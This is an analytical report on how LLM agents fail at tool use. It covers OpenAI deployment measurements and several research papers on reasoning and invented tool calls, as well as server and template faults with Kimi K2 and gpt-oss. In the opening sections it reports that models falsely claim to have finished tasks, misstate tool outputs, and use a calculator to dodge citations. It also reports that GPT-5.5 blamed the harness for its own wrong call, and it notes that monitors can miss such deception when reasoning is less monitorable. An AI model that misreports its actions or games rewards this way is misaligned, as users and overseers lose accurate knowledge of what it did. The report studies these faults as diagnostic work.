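| Misstates a tool's output or invents a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
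| Uses the browser as a calculator and implies a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claims to have finished a task it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Claims experiences in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |

Calculator hacking and false statements about tools both became about 3.2 times as common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and chance is unlikely to explain the increases. If each sampled conversation contributed one response, calculator hacking occurred in about 22 of 200,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and about 246 of 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Both behaviours remained rare in GPT-5.4, with calculator hacking in roughly 1 response in 2,800 and false statements about tools in 1 in 480.

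The rates are per response, not per tool call. A model that calls tools three times as often has about three times as many opportunities to misreport a call, so GPT-5.4 may not have misreported a larger share of its calls. The study does not report how often the models called tools.

The increase in false statements about tools was more likely caused by the model or the tools it was given than by changes in what users asked for. The forecast rate, based on GPT-5.4's responses to conversations recorded when people were using GPT-5.2, was already three times GPT-5.2's rate. A more direct comparison would have both models answer the same messages with the same tools.

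The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, the largest error for any behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, including a different pipeline for generating responses. A developer could easily repeat this mistake with other tool-calling faults. If a model abuses a tool, a test that does not reproduce that tool faithfully may make the problem seem to have nearly disappeared.

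Calculator hacking also persisted after OpenAI had identified it. The rate for GPT-5.4 could mean that OpenAI had not fully corrected the reward, that the model had learned the behavior from the outputs of earlier models, or that the model used the browser more. The study does not test these possibilities.

### What the 2026 system cards measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes an early use of this method before a release. OpenAI used GPT-5.2 conversations to forecast several kinds of deception, including one called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". This appears to be another name for calculator hacking, and it suggests that the behaviour has a second benefit for the model, since using the calculator leaves it with no web pages to cite.

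OpenAI concluded from the forecasts that the release was unlikely to cause very significant increases in misaligned behaviour. That conclusion looks somewhat optimistic for tool use, where Williams and colleagues later found that two rates had roughly tripled. But OpenAI was mainly looking for sharp rises in the most worrying categories, and a threefold rise in a rare fault may not have counted as one.

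All these rates come from ChatGPT. The sample excludes Codex, the API, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about coding agents. Coding agents are also harder to simulate because their calls depend on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the real services would risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

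Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model produce the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of network services. Without these aids, another model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for real in 11.6% of cases. With all of them, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original session matters partly because it contains real tool failures, which the researchers say often lead models to misbehave. The use of broken tools in GPT-5's training relied on the same link between tool failures and misbehavior.

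OpenAI used these simulations again in its system card for GPT-5.5, applying them to disallowed content in chats. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging for coding agents, but the figure combines different kinds of behaviour, and a false claim to have run tests might not count as high severity.

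A lower count can also mean that the monitor missed more cases. The graders that look for deception read the model's reasoning, which often reveals that a claim is false. OpenAI's Astra system card reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that it is harder for a monitor to infer relevant facts about Astra's behaviour. If the monitor for the Codex tasks relied on the model's reasoning, this change could explain some of the reduction in flags.

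This problem should affect false reports of tool use less than other kinds of deception. A monitor may need the reasoning to tell whether a model doubts a fact, but it can check the record of calls to see whether the model ran a test. OpenAI now monitors all tool-using sessions in Astra's external deployment for misalignment, so it could use that record to publish a rate of false reports. A useful measure would count false claims per tool call and per completed coding task, and distinguish calls that never happened from misread results.

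### GPT-5.5 and the "misrouted" call

A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.5 claims it's trying to call a certain tool*, describes a different fault. The developer's company was building its own harness, in which `ci_exec` took a shell command and `crawl` took a web address to start from. GPT-5.5 sometimes made this call:

```json
{
  "name": "crawl",
  "arguments": {"seed_url": "cd /workspace && pwd"}
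}
```

GPT-5.5 passed a shell command to `crawl`, which was clearly the wrong tool. It then told the user that it had requested `ci_exec` and that the harness had run `crawl` instead, but the developer's records showed that the model had requested `crawl`.

This is an unconfirmed anecdote. The developer could not reproduce the fault reliably, although some users encountered it repeatedly. GPT-5.5 was the only OpenAI model the company had tried in this harness, so the report cannot show that the problem is new or specific to this version.

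Iyer found that schema checks cannot catch this kind of mix-up, because `crawl` accepts any string as `seed_url`. The model may have picked the wrong tool name and then completed the call in the form that tool required. A model writes the tool's name before the arguments, so one unlikely choice of name can determine the key that follows. Constrained decoding would guarantee this, because it would block the key `command` after `crawl`. It is unclear from the post whether strict mode was on.

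The denial could then arise in the next turn, when the model's history contains a call that makes no sense and an unexpected result, but may not contain the reasoning behind the call. A routing fault is a plausible explanation given that history, and real harnesses do have such faults. A user on the forum argues, without evidence, that GPT-5.5 tends to distrust the history it receives.

The developer also considered a fault in the company's own software. The API sends a tool call in small pieces, and the harness assembles them by their index numbers. If two calls received the same index, the harness could attach the wrong name to a set of arguments. But this would not change the key `command` to `seed_url`, and the validator would have rejected a `crawl` call with the key `command`. An assembly fault is therefore unlikely, but it can't be ruled out completely because the company stores only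 the assembled calls.

Several logs would settle the question:

- **The raw pieces from the API**, with their index numbers and call identifiers. If they contain `ci_exec` and `command`, the harness changed the call. If they contain `crawl` and `seed_url`, the harness is not to blame.
- **OpenAI's record of the model's tokens.** The API has already parsed the model's output before the developer receives it, so only this record could rule out a fault on OpenAI's side.
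- **The next request to the API.** This would show whether the history correctly listed the call to `crawl` when the model denied making it.
- **The settings for reasoning and strict mode**, which affect how the model chose the tool and its arguments.

With those logs, the developer could also replay the conversation many times and measure how often GPT-5.5 denied making its call. In half the replays, the developer could set the harness to replace the tool the model called with a different one. If the model blamed the harness equally often with and without the swap, its reports would not help the developer find real routing faults.

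## Whether reasoning itself produces invented tool calls

OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 and o3-mini all reported Python runs that never happened. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning itself may lead models to invent tool calls. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this in *The Reasoning Trap*. They gave models requests that no available tool could fulfil, and the models with more reasoning invented or misused tools more often. The direction of the effect is consistent, but their key experiment cannot fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of successful training, and a study of longer tasks found the opposite.

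Reasoning could produce invented tool calls in two ways. Training a model to reason may make it more likely to invent calls, even when it writes no reasoning before them. Alternatively, the reasoning it writes just before a call may lead it to invent one. A developer would have to change the training to fix the first problem, but shortening the reasoning or switching it off might be enough to fix the second.

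### Requests that no available tool can fulfil

Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called SimpleToolHalluBench. They took 349 tools from an existing safety test for agents and had a GPT-4o model write two requests for each. Annotators then removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory, which left 296 tools. The benchmark has two conditions:

- **No tool.** The user names a tool, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool", but the prompt offers none.
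- **Irrelevant tool.** The user describes a task without naming a tool, and the prompt offers one tool that cannot do it.

In both conditions, the model should state that it lacks the right tool. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judges each response and counts it as a hallucination if the tested model uses the missing tool, claims to have it, tries to create it, or simply answers the question. The benchmark therefore measures more than hallucinated calls, since a made-up restaurant address counts even if the model never wrote a call.

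Some details of the test make errors more likely. When the user names a tool, that is some evidence that it exists. In the irrelevant-tool condition, the prompt gives long instructions for calling tools but none for what to do if no tool is suitable.

The judging may also put reasoning models at a disadvantage. In the paper's examples, the judged response includes the model's reasoning, which gives the judge more text to find fault with. One response labelled a hallucination consists only of the thought that updating a vehicle's sensor calibration might help in choosing a route. The researchers checked a subset of the judgments by hand and agreed with the vast majority, but did not report the agreement rate.

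### Four ways of adding reasoning

In the first experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on synthetic tasks that require several tools, following a method called ReCall, and tested it every 100 steps. Its task reward rose, and so did its hallucination rate in both conditions. The trained model hallucinated in 90.2% of cases with no tool and in every case with an irrelevant one.

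Practice with tools could explain this without any effect of reasoning. The researchers therefore trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that involve no tools, and both rates rose again. In one example, the user asked the mathematics-trained model to change the end date of project timeline TL_001. The only tool on offer changed vehicle routes, and the model wrote this call:

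```json
{"name": "adjust_vehicle_route", "arguments": {"route_name": "TL_001"}}
```

This is a request for one tool placed in the arguments of another, like GPT-5.5's shell command in a `crawl` call. However, the training did not cause every printed error. When a user asked for the restaurant's address, the mathematics-trained model made one up in almost the same words as the original model.

The third comparison used an existing Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. The fourth used existing Qwen3 models with a thinking mode that the user can switch on and off. An appendix adds four pairs of ordinary and reasoning models. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

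| Models compared | No tool, ordinary | No tool, reasoning | Irrelevant tool, ordinary | Irrelevant tool, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and R1 distillation | 34.8 | 74.3 | 54.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1 | 5.4 | 36.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1 | 8.8 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct and Thinking | 3.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking | 3.7 | 6.1 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
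| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2, Instruct and Thinking | 1.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 21.3 |

The two pairs with switchable thinking best isolate the effect of reasoning, because each pair is the same model with thinking turned on and off. In the other pairs, the models may also differ in parts of their training unrelated to reasoning.

Only one of the four increases in these two pairs is clearly larger than chance would explain. With an irrelevant tool, Qwen3-8B hallucinated on 107 of 296 requests without thinking and 168 with thinking. Qwen3-32B did so on 138 without thinking and 150 with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

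The rate rose in both conditions for all seven pairs, and this consistency is more persuasive than most of the individual results. If reasoning had no effect and each pair were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven rising in a given condition would be 1/128. The size of the effect is much less certain. It ranges from 1.3 to 39.5 percentage points, and in Kimi K2, the largest model, it is only 3.4 points with no tool and 5.8 with an irrelevant one.

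### Training with and without reasoning

Reinforcement learning might cause the errors whether or not the model reasons. To test this, Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning but without reasoning.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination rate, no tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 0.45 |

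The paper's best evidence that reasoning matters is that training with reasoning raised the hallucination rate by 55.4 points, compared with 6.6 points for training without it. The smaller increase could be due to chance in a test of this size. If reinforcement learning alone were responsible, the two increases should have been more alike.

But the model that reasoned also learned the task much better, with its reward rising by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other model. It may hallucinate more because training changed it more, or because it learned more thoroughly that calling tools leads to reward. Hallucinations still increased more with reasoning relative to the gain in reward, by about 2.4 points per 0.01 of reward compared with 1.1. That calculation assumes hallucinations rise in proportion to reward, which may be wrong.

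Testing the saved checkpoints could reduce this confound. At some point in the training with reasoning, the reward must have passed 0.28. If the model hallucinated in about 41% of cases at that point, the difference would come from how much each model had learned. A much higher rate would be better evidence that reasoning itself increases hallucination.

Another possible explanation is that training would never have rewarded a model for declining a task. Every synthetic task came with the tools it needed, and every mathematics problem had an answer, so training would have made the model less willing to decline. The fault would then lie in the choice of tasks and rewards, and a model that learned the tasks better would be even less willing to decline. OpenAI's work on gpt-5-thinking supports this explanation, because rewarding that reasoning model for admitting failure on impossible tasks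 made it much more honest than o3.

One version of the paper's abstract claims to "demonstrate a causal relationship" between reasoning and tool hallucination. The revised 2026 paper describes the effect more cautiously, as "most closely associated with reasoning itself", which fits the evidence better. It also rules out a general loss of instruction-following as the explanation.

### Changes inside the model

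Yin and colleagues also looked for a mechanism by comparing the mathematics-trained model's internal activations with those of the original. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models represent the same inputs. For each layer, the matrices X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then describe how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, and

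CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)).

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how closely the two patterns of similarity match. CKA is 1 for identical representations and 0 for completely dissimilar ones.

CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests from the tool benchmark. The researchers conclude that training in mathematical reasoning disturbs the model's handling of tools as a side effect.

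Another analysis in the appendix complicates this account. In the model trained on tools, CKA fell to about 0.86–0.88 in the first few layers for both tool tasks and mathematics problems, so the changes were not specific to tools. Yet this model hallucinated in 90.2% of cases where it had no tool. CKA also measures only how much a representation has changed, and a model that had learned to decline impossible requests might represent them very differently too.

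The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell correct responses from hallucinated ones using the mathematics-trained model's activations. It worked best on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) in the later layers, but even there it was only about 64% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. This is some evidence that the activations differ when the model hallucinates, but it is too weak to identify a cause or to build a reliable detector.

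### Preference training and its cost

The researchers tried two remedies on the tool-trained model. The first was a prompt instruction to use only the tools provided in the prompt. The second was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When the right tool was missing, the preferred response was to admit this and the rejected one was to invent a tool and its output. When the tool was available, the preferred response was to call it and the rejected one was to refuse.

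For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [(s⁺ − s⁻) − (s⁺ᵣ − s⁻ᵣ)]).

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the log-probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected responses, and s⁺ᵣ and s⁻ᵣ are the log-probabilities from a fixed reference model. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response more strongly than the reference model does.

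| Tool-trained Qwen2.5-7B | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The instruction made little difference. DPO reduced hallucinations considerably, but the model lost almost half the reward it had gained in training. It still hallucinated more than the original Qwen2.5-7B, whose hallucination rate without a tool was 34.8%.

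These results also give more reason to think that the comparison of training with and without reasoning is confounded. Reward and the hallucination rate without a tool rise together across the four models: 0.22 and 34.8% for the original model, 0.28 and 41.4% for the one trained without reasoning, 0.34 and 55.8% for the DPO model, and 0.45 and 90.2% for the tool-trained model. A general tendency to call tools could raise both numbers, whether or not the model reasons.

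Tests of two remedies on one 7B model are not enough to support Yin and colleagues' claim that the trade-off is fundamental. They acknowledge that they did not test other remedies, such as new rewards or supervision of individual steps. A later training method for Qwen3-8B improved both abilities at once.

### The length of reasoning before a call

If written reasoning causes invented calls, longer reasoning might cause more of them. Qi (2026) tested this in *Brief Is Better*, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 single requests, each with two to four functions to choose from. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The software cut off this reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, and the model then wrote its call.

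| Reasoning tokens | Invented function | Wrong function from the list | Correct call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 30.5% | 44.0% |
| 32 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 64.0% |
| 64 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 58.0% |
| 128 | 8.5% | 10.5% | 51.5% |
| 256 | 18.0% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| 512 | 20.0% | 32.5% | 22.5% |

A little reasoning helped the model pick the right function, but with 256 tokens of reasoning, it picked the wrong function or invented one in 46% of cases. For one weather request, it chose correctly after 32 tokens but called `photosynthesis.process` after 256.

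That name suggests that the model had started working on a different problem. It never stopped reasoning before it reached the token limit. Qi takes this to mean that the software did not push the model past a natural stopping point. But a model that keeps writing after it has settled on a function may still drift from the request. With a 256-token limit, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini ended its reasoning early in 68% of cases. Its calls were still correct 66.5% of the time at that limit, compared with 29.5% without reasoning.

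Two remedies worked without retraining. When the prompt made the model name a function at the start of its reasoning, it invented none and was as accurate as with 32 tokens of free reasoning. Restricting the final function name to the list provided raised accuracy after 256 tokens of reasoning from 25.0% to 58.0%. Long reasoning therefore hurt this small model mostly in its choice of function.

Neither Qwen2.5 nor Phi-3-mini is a trained reasoning model, and Qi notes that reasoning models may do best with much longer reasoning. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models answer questions about things that do not exist, offers some support for this. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one, although reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones in that test. These results come from questions rather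 than tool calls, but they fit the view that training matters more than the amount of reasoning a model writes.

### Overthinking in software tasks

In an earlier study of reasoning models in code repositories, *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking information from the environment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each rollout for overthinking from 0 to 10, without being shown whether the agent had solved the task.

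The study describes three patterns. Some agents planned at length and did little. Others gave up, or declared the task finished without checking. The third pattern, "rogue actions", is closest to an invented call. An agent wrote several dependent calls in one turn and assumed each would succeed, so the later calls relied on results it had not received.

Reasoning models averaged a score of 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores solved fewer issues. The paper's introduction describes the difference as nearly threefold, but these averages differ by a factor of about 1.6. The scores also do not count invented files or tools, so they cannot show that reasoning models made more hallucinated calls.

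Several results in the same paper suggest that reasoning is not the main cause:

- OpenAI's o1 scored slightly lower for overthinking at high reasoning effort (2.4) than at low effort (2.8), and solved more issues (29.1% compared with 21.0%).
- DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.
- QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 2.28, and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31.
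- When o1 used its built-in tool-calling interface instead of writing calls as text, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%.

Changing the interface affected o1 much more than changing its reasoning effort. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the interface explains all of the improvement, because the same change helped o1 much less on another benchmark. The models they tested are also old by now.

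### Lazy reasoning in longer conversations

*D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the kind of reasoning matters more than the amount. The paper sorts Qwen3 models' thoughts during tool-use tasks into four types: breaking down the task, reflecting on errors, checking results, and drawing deductions. In conversations with several requests, Qwen3-8B wrote many reflections but rarely broke down the task. The paper calls this long but unproductive pattern "lazy reasoning".

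To test whether longer reasoning helped, one study selected tasks that a model solved in exactly 10 of 20 attempts. In mathematics, longer reasoning with more reflection was associated with correct answers over part of the range. In multi-turn tool tasks, correct and incorrect attempts had almost the same distribution of lengths and reflections, so the extra reasoning had no visible benefit.

In one of the study's examples, a user asks for a travel budget equivalent to 50,000 RMB, but the budget tool requires dollars. Qwen3-8B works out that it must convert the amount first, yet it writes the conversion call and the budget call at once. Because it does not have the converted amount, it puts the placeholder `exchanged_value` in the budget call. This resembles the rogue actions that Cuadron and colleagues saw in coding agents. After the study's training, the model made the conversion call first,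 received 7142.86, and used that number in the budget call.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model uses a known solution to divide the task into steps, writes reasoning and a tool call for each step, and trains on the combined result. This makes its attempts so similar that GRPO often has no differences to learn from, so in those cases the second stage gives uncertain tokens a small bonus to restore some variety.

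Qwen3-8B's accuracy on multi-turn tasks rose from 33.0% to 63.8%. The share of errors that the researchers attributed to lazy reasoning fell from 45% to 6%. This drop in lazy reasoning is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measure depends on how often the model reflects, which the first stage of training directly reduces.

The study also bears on the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found. Its training data included requests for which no tool was suitable. In the paper's breakdown by training stage, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these requests rose from 79.1% to 89.4%, and it also became much better at multi-turn tasks. The main results table swaps the columns for suitable and unsuitable tools relative to this breakdown, apparently because of a labelling error. If the breakdown is right, a reasoning model can learn both to use tools better and to decline unsuitable ones more reliably.

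Before this training, the Qwen3 models already did better on requests without a suitable tool with thinking enabled. That conflicts with the increase for Qwen3-8B in *The Reasoning Trap*, but the two benchmarks may reward different behaviour. Xu and colleagues define these requests as ones that need no tool, while in SimpleToolHalluBench the user needs a tool that is missing. A model that thinks and then answers directly could pass the first test and fail the second.

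### Agents that can check their environment

The SimpleToolHalluBench results may not transfer to coding agents. Each test is a single request, with no files to inspect and no chance of finding the missing tool later. A coding agent usually has a shell, so it can do most tasks with the tools it has, and if it invents a file name, it can often use the error message to correct the mistake. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that errors may behave differently over several steps.

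Coding agents without trained reasoning also invent files and symbols. The rollouts in which Shan and colleagues found these hallucinations came mostly from ordinary Llama and Qwen models. Failed rollouts with calls that referred to invented files or symbols contained 5.3 such calls on average. Reasoning is therefore not necessary for these errors, though it could still make them more common.

The clearest contrary result comes from agents that operate desktop software. *Screenshots or Tools?* compared the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 309 tasks, using the same harness and 120 tools for both. The Thinking model invented no tool names, while the Instruct model invented 97. Adding the tools raised the Thinking model's success rate by 4.0 points and lowered the Instruct model's by 5.9.

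All 97 came from two tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often the model invents names in general. The difference in false reports of success is more informative. The Instruct model wrongly ended tasks as successful in 33.0% of cases, compared with 21.7% for the Thinking model. As in most of the pairs in *The Reasoning Trap*, the two versions differ in more than their reasoning, so the paper treats the result as an association.

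Reasoning may help with some parts of an agent's work and harm others. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with and without extended thinking. Thinking lowered Opus's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on what it had observed, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on what would happen next. Sonnet showed the same pattern. If this carries over to coding, reasoning should help an agent copy a file path it has seen, but make it more likely to trust an imagined result of a command it has not run.

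Researchers could test whether reasoning itself produces invented tool calls by running one model on coding tasks with thinking on and off, starting from the same points in the same repositories. They could count the invented calls with a checker such as StateMirror, and separate names the agent had already seen from names it had to guess. They would also have to keep the harness fixed, because it can produce invented results of its own.

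*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 rollouts by proprietary models in which no tool had run. In 462 of them, the model had written a call and a final answer as text in the same output. The parser gave priority to the answer, so the harness ended the rollout without running the call, and the user received a result that the model had predicted, not one from the tool. Switching Qwen2.5-14B from this text format to its built-in tool-calling interface raised the share of rollouts with a tool call from 61% to 93.5%.

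## Failures caused by the software that serves the model

The same model can call tools well on one server and badly on another. A server can give the model a defective prompt that keeps it from writing the call, or fail to parse a call that the model wrote correctly. Both errors look to the user like the model's mistakes. The best-documented case is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, because anyone can download its weights and compare their own server with Moonshot's.

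### Kimi K2 on two servers

Moonshot publishes a test that, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of conversations with tool definitions to another host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. A developer writing for vLLM ran the test on K2-Instruct-0905 with about 4,000 requests, before and after a series of fixes.

| Measure | Moonshot's API | vLLM before the fixes | vLLM after the fixes |
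|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Calls that failed the schema check | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid share of calls | 100% | 88% | 76% |

Before the fixes, vLLM returned 17% as many valid calls as Moonshot's service. After the fixes, the number of valid calls from vLLM rose more than fourfold, to either 1,007 or 971. The post's text gives the lower figure, which may come from a different run.

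The developer found three faults. In the most damaging one, the prompt ended without the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Kimi's chat template adds these markers only if the server passes it a setting called `add_generation_prompt`. Kimi's tokenizer accepted this setting through a catch-all for extra parameters, but vLLM, as a security measure, passes on only the parameters that a tokenizer declares by name. vLLM therefore dropped the setting without an error message, and K2 continued the conversation's text instead of replying. When the developer built the prompt outside vLLM and sent the finished text to the model, most of the failures disappeared. Moonshot then declared the setting by name.

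The second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. An assistant message that consists only of a call has an empty text field. vLLM converted the empty string into a list, which Kimi's template could not handle, so the template copied the list into the prompt as literal text:

```
[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
```

This fragment therefore appeared in K2's input in front of the model's earlier calls. A coding agent's history can contain hundreds of such messages, so the fault would probably do more harm in a long session than in a short chat.

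The third fault caused vLLM to discard calls that were otherwise sound. K2 labels each call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM's parser split the identifier at the full stop to find the tool's name. If the history contained calls from another system with identifiers such as `search:0`, K2 sometimes copied that format and wrote `search:2`. The parser found no full stop, failed, and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's API prevents this by renaming all identifiers in the history before passing it to K2. A user who switches models mid-session could run into the same fault, because the history passed to the new model contains the old one's identifiers.

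The post has no separate figures for each fix. It also shows that K2 itself caused some of the remaining errors by calling tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API blocks such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding. vLLM lacked this component at the time.

The gap between the two servers therefore arose partly because vLLM's faults made K2 look worse than it was, and partly because the Enforcer made it look better. Without the Enforcer, Moonshot's own service might also have returned hallucinated calls, so its perfect score does not reflect the weights alone.

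### Reasoning versions and other hosts

Neither K2-Instruct-0905 nor the original K2-Instruct is a reasoning model. NVIDIA's documentation compares the original with several models that had thinking switched off. K2 Thinking is a reasoning model, and K2.5 can run with or without thinking. The three faults therefore did not depend on reasoning, but they arose in the prompt and the parser, so they could affect a reasoning model too.

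Moonshot AI has reported similar trouble with the later versions. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes K2's performance as inconsistent across hosts. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company attributes much of the feedback about strange benchmark scores for K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings, which control how freely the model departs from its most probable tokens. Its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. But Moonshot also found a widespread difference between its own API and those of the various infrastructure providers it tested.

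Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. It also has an interest in fixing the problem, and gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their software before release. The expanded verifier first checks the sampling settings. Its other tests include a tool-call test and a long mathematics test meant to expose faulty caching and damage from storing the weights at lower precision.

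*The Benchmark Gap*, by the model host Fireworks AI, reports that a fault in the company's own service during the launch of K2.5 put the word "none" into the prompt and confused the model. It also reports that a gateway under heavy load returned empty responses marked as successful, so clients never retried them. An agent that received one could treat it as a turn without a tool call.

Fireworks AI also found that K2.5's output was unstable when the model used thinking and tools together. Fireworks could not trace the instability to its own software and attributes it to the model. It also points out that Moonshot's tool-calling test runs only with thinking off. If so, a host could pass that test and still serve K2.5 badly in the mode that a coding agent is most likely to use.

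### Templates and parsers in OpenAI's harmony format

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which are reasoning models, use a documented format called harmony, so it is possible to see exactly where a call can go wrong. The model writes its reasoning to a channel called `analysis`, its function calls to `commentary` and its answer to `final`. As the example in OpenAI's harmony guide shows, a call also names a recipient and a content type. For the shopping-cart edit, the parts would be as follows:

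| Part of the call | Content | Possible result of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | `commentary` | The server returns the call to the user as text |
| Recipient | `functions.edit` | The harness cannot tell which tool to run |
| Content type | `json` | The server does not know where to apply a JSON mask |
| Body | The path, the old text and the new text | The tool runs with missing or wrong arguments |
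| Closing marker | A token that ends the call | The parser rejects the call or never completes it |

A tool call can fail because of a problem in the message header even when the model writes the body perfectly. The documentation for ppxai, a small software project, describes an error in which vLLM finds unexpected tokens in the header of a gpt-oss message. It also describes calls that appear as JSON in the ordinary text of a reply. The project offers a mode that bypasses vLLM's harmony parser.

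A user's post on the LangChain forum, *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, describes an agent that completed tasks with a couple of tool calls but failed on tasks with about five or more. In the longer tasks, the model's raw call came back as text, and the agent software treated it as the final answer and stopped. The user tried for weeks to find the cause without success. Earlier calls in the same run had parsed correctly, so the parser could generally read the format. The model may have written a slightly different header once the history grew long, or the server may have mishandled a valid one.

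The template can introduce a problem before the model writes anything. Another user's report, *remove "commentary" from the valid channel list*, points out that the default gpt-oss template lists `commentary` as a valid channel even when the request contains no tools. The report claims dramatic gains in accuracy from removing it. This is one user's result, but the mechanism is plausible because the prompt lists the channel for tool calls as available. A template like this could raise the error rate in a test such as SimpleToolHalluBench, which offers no tool in half its cases, and a researcher might then blame the model's training.

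Server faults can also distort published scores. Fireworks AI reran tool-calling benchmarks after fixing a fault in its harmony tokenizer, and believes OpenAI under-reported gpt-oss's results by 5–10%, but says a different test set-up could explain the gap.

OpenAI's software library avoids some of these problems by converting the conversation directly into token numbers and parsing the model's reply from token numbers too. This helps coding agents, which sometimes edit files that contain the text of a marker. Marker tokens have their own numbers, so a parser that reads tokens can normally distinguish a real marker from the same characters in a source file.

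Faults that return a call as text are visible, but Red Hat lists several others that are not. It gives no measurements of them. A parser that looks for arguments under the wrong label may cause the tool to run with empty values. A parser may also keep only the first of several calls, or take arguments from the model's reasoning instead of from the call. In each case, what the harness runs differs from what the model requested. If the model then told the user that its call had been different, as GPT-5.5 did about the `crawl` tool, that statement would be correct.

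### Why an agent needs its earlier reasoning

Serving software also has to decide which parts of the model's output to send back in the next request. It always includes the calls and their results, but it may leave out the reasoning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on the reasoning models of the Chinese company MiniMax, writes the two possibilities roughly like this:

history kept in full = earlier history + reasoning + call + result

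history without reasoning = earlier history + call + result

Suppose the agent reads `src/cart.py` and `src/invoice.py` and concludes that the invoice already multiplies by quantity, so only the cart needs correcting. If the software drops this reasoning, the next request contains both files but not the conclusion. The model has to work it out again, using more tokens, and may reach a different conclusion.

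MiniMax (2025) tested its M2 model with the earlier reasoning kept and discarded:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| Tau² | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

The loss is smallest on SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark here that tests code repair. The 2.2-point drop amounts to 11 of its 500 issues, which could be chance if MiniMax ran each setting once. A coding agent may lose less because it can reread its edits and rerun the tests. In Tau², which simulates customer service, and BrowseComp, which tests web research, more of what the agent has worked out may exist only in its reasoning.

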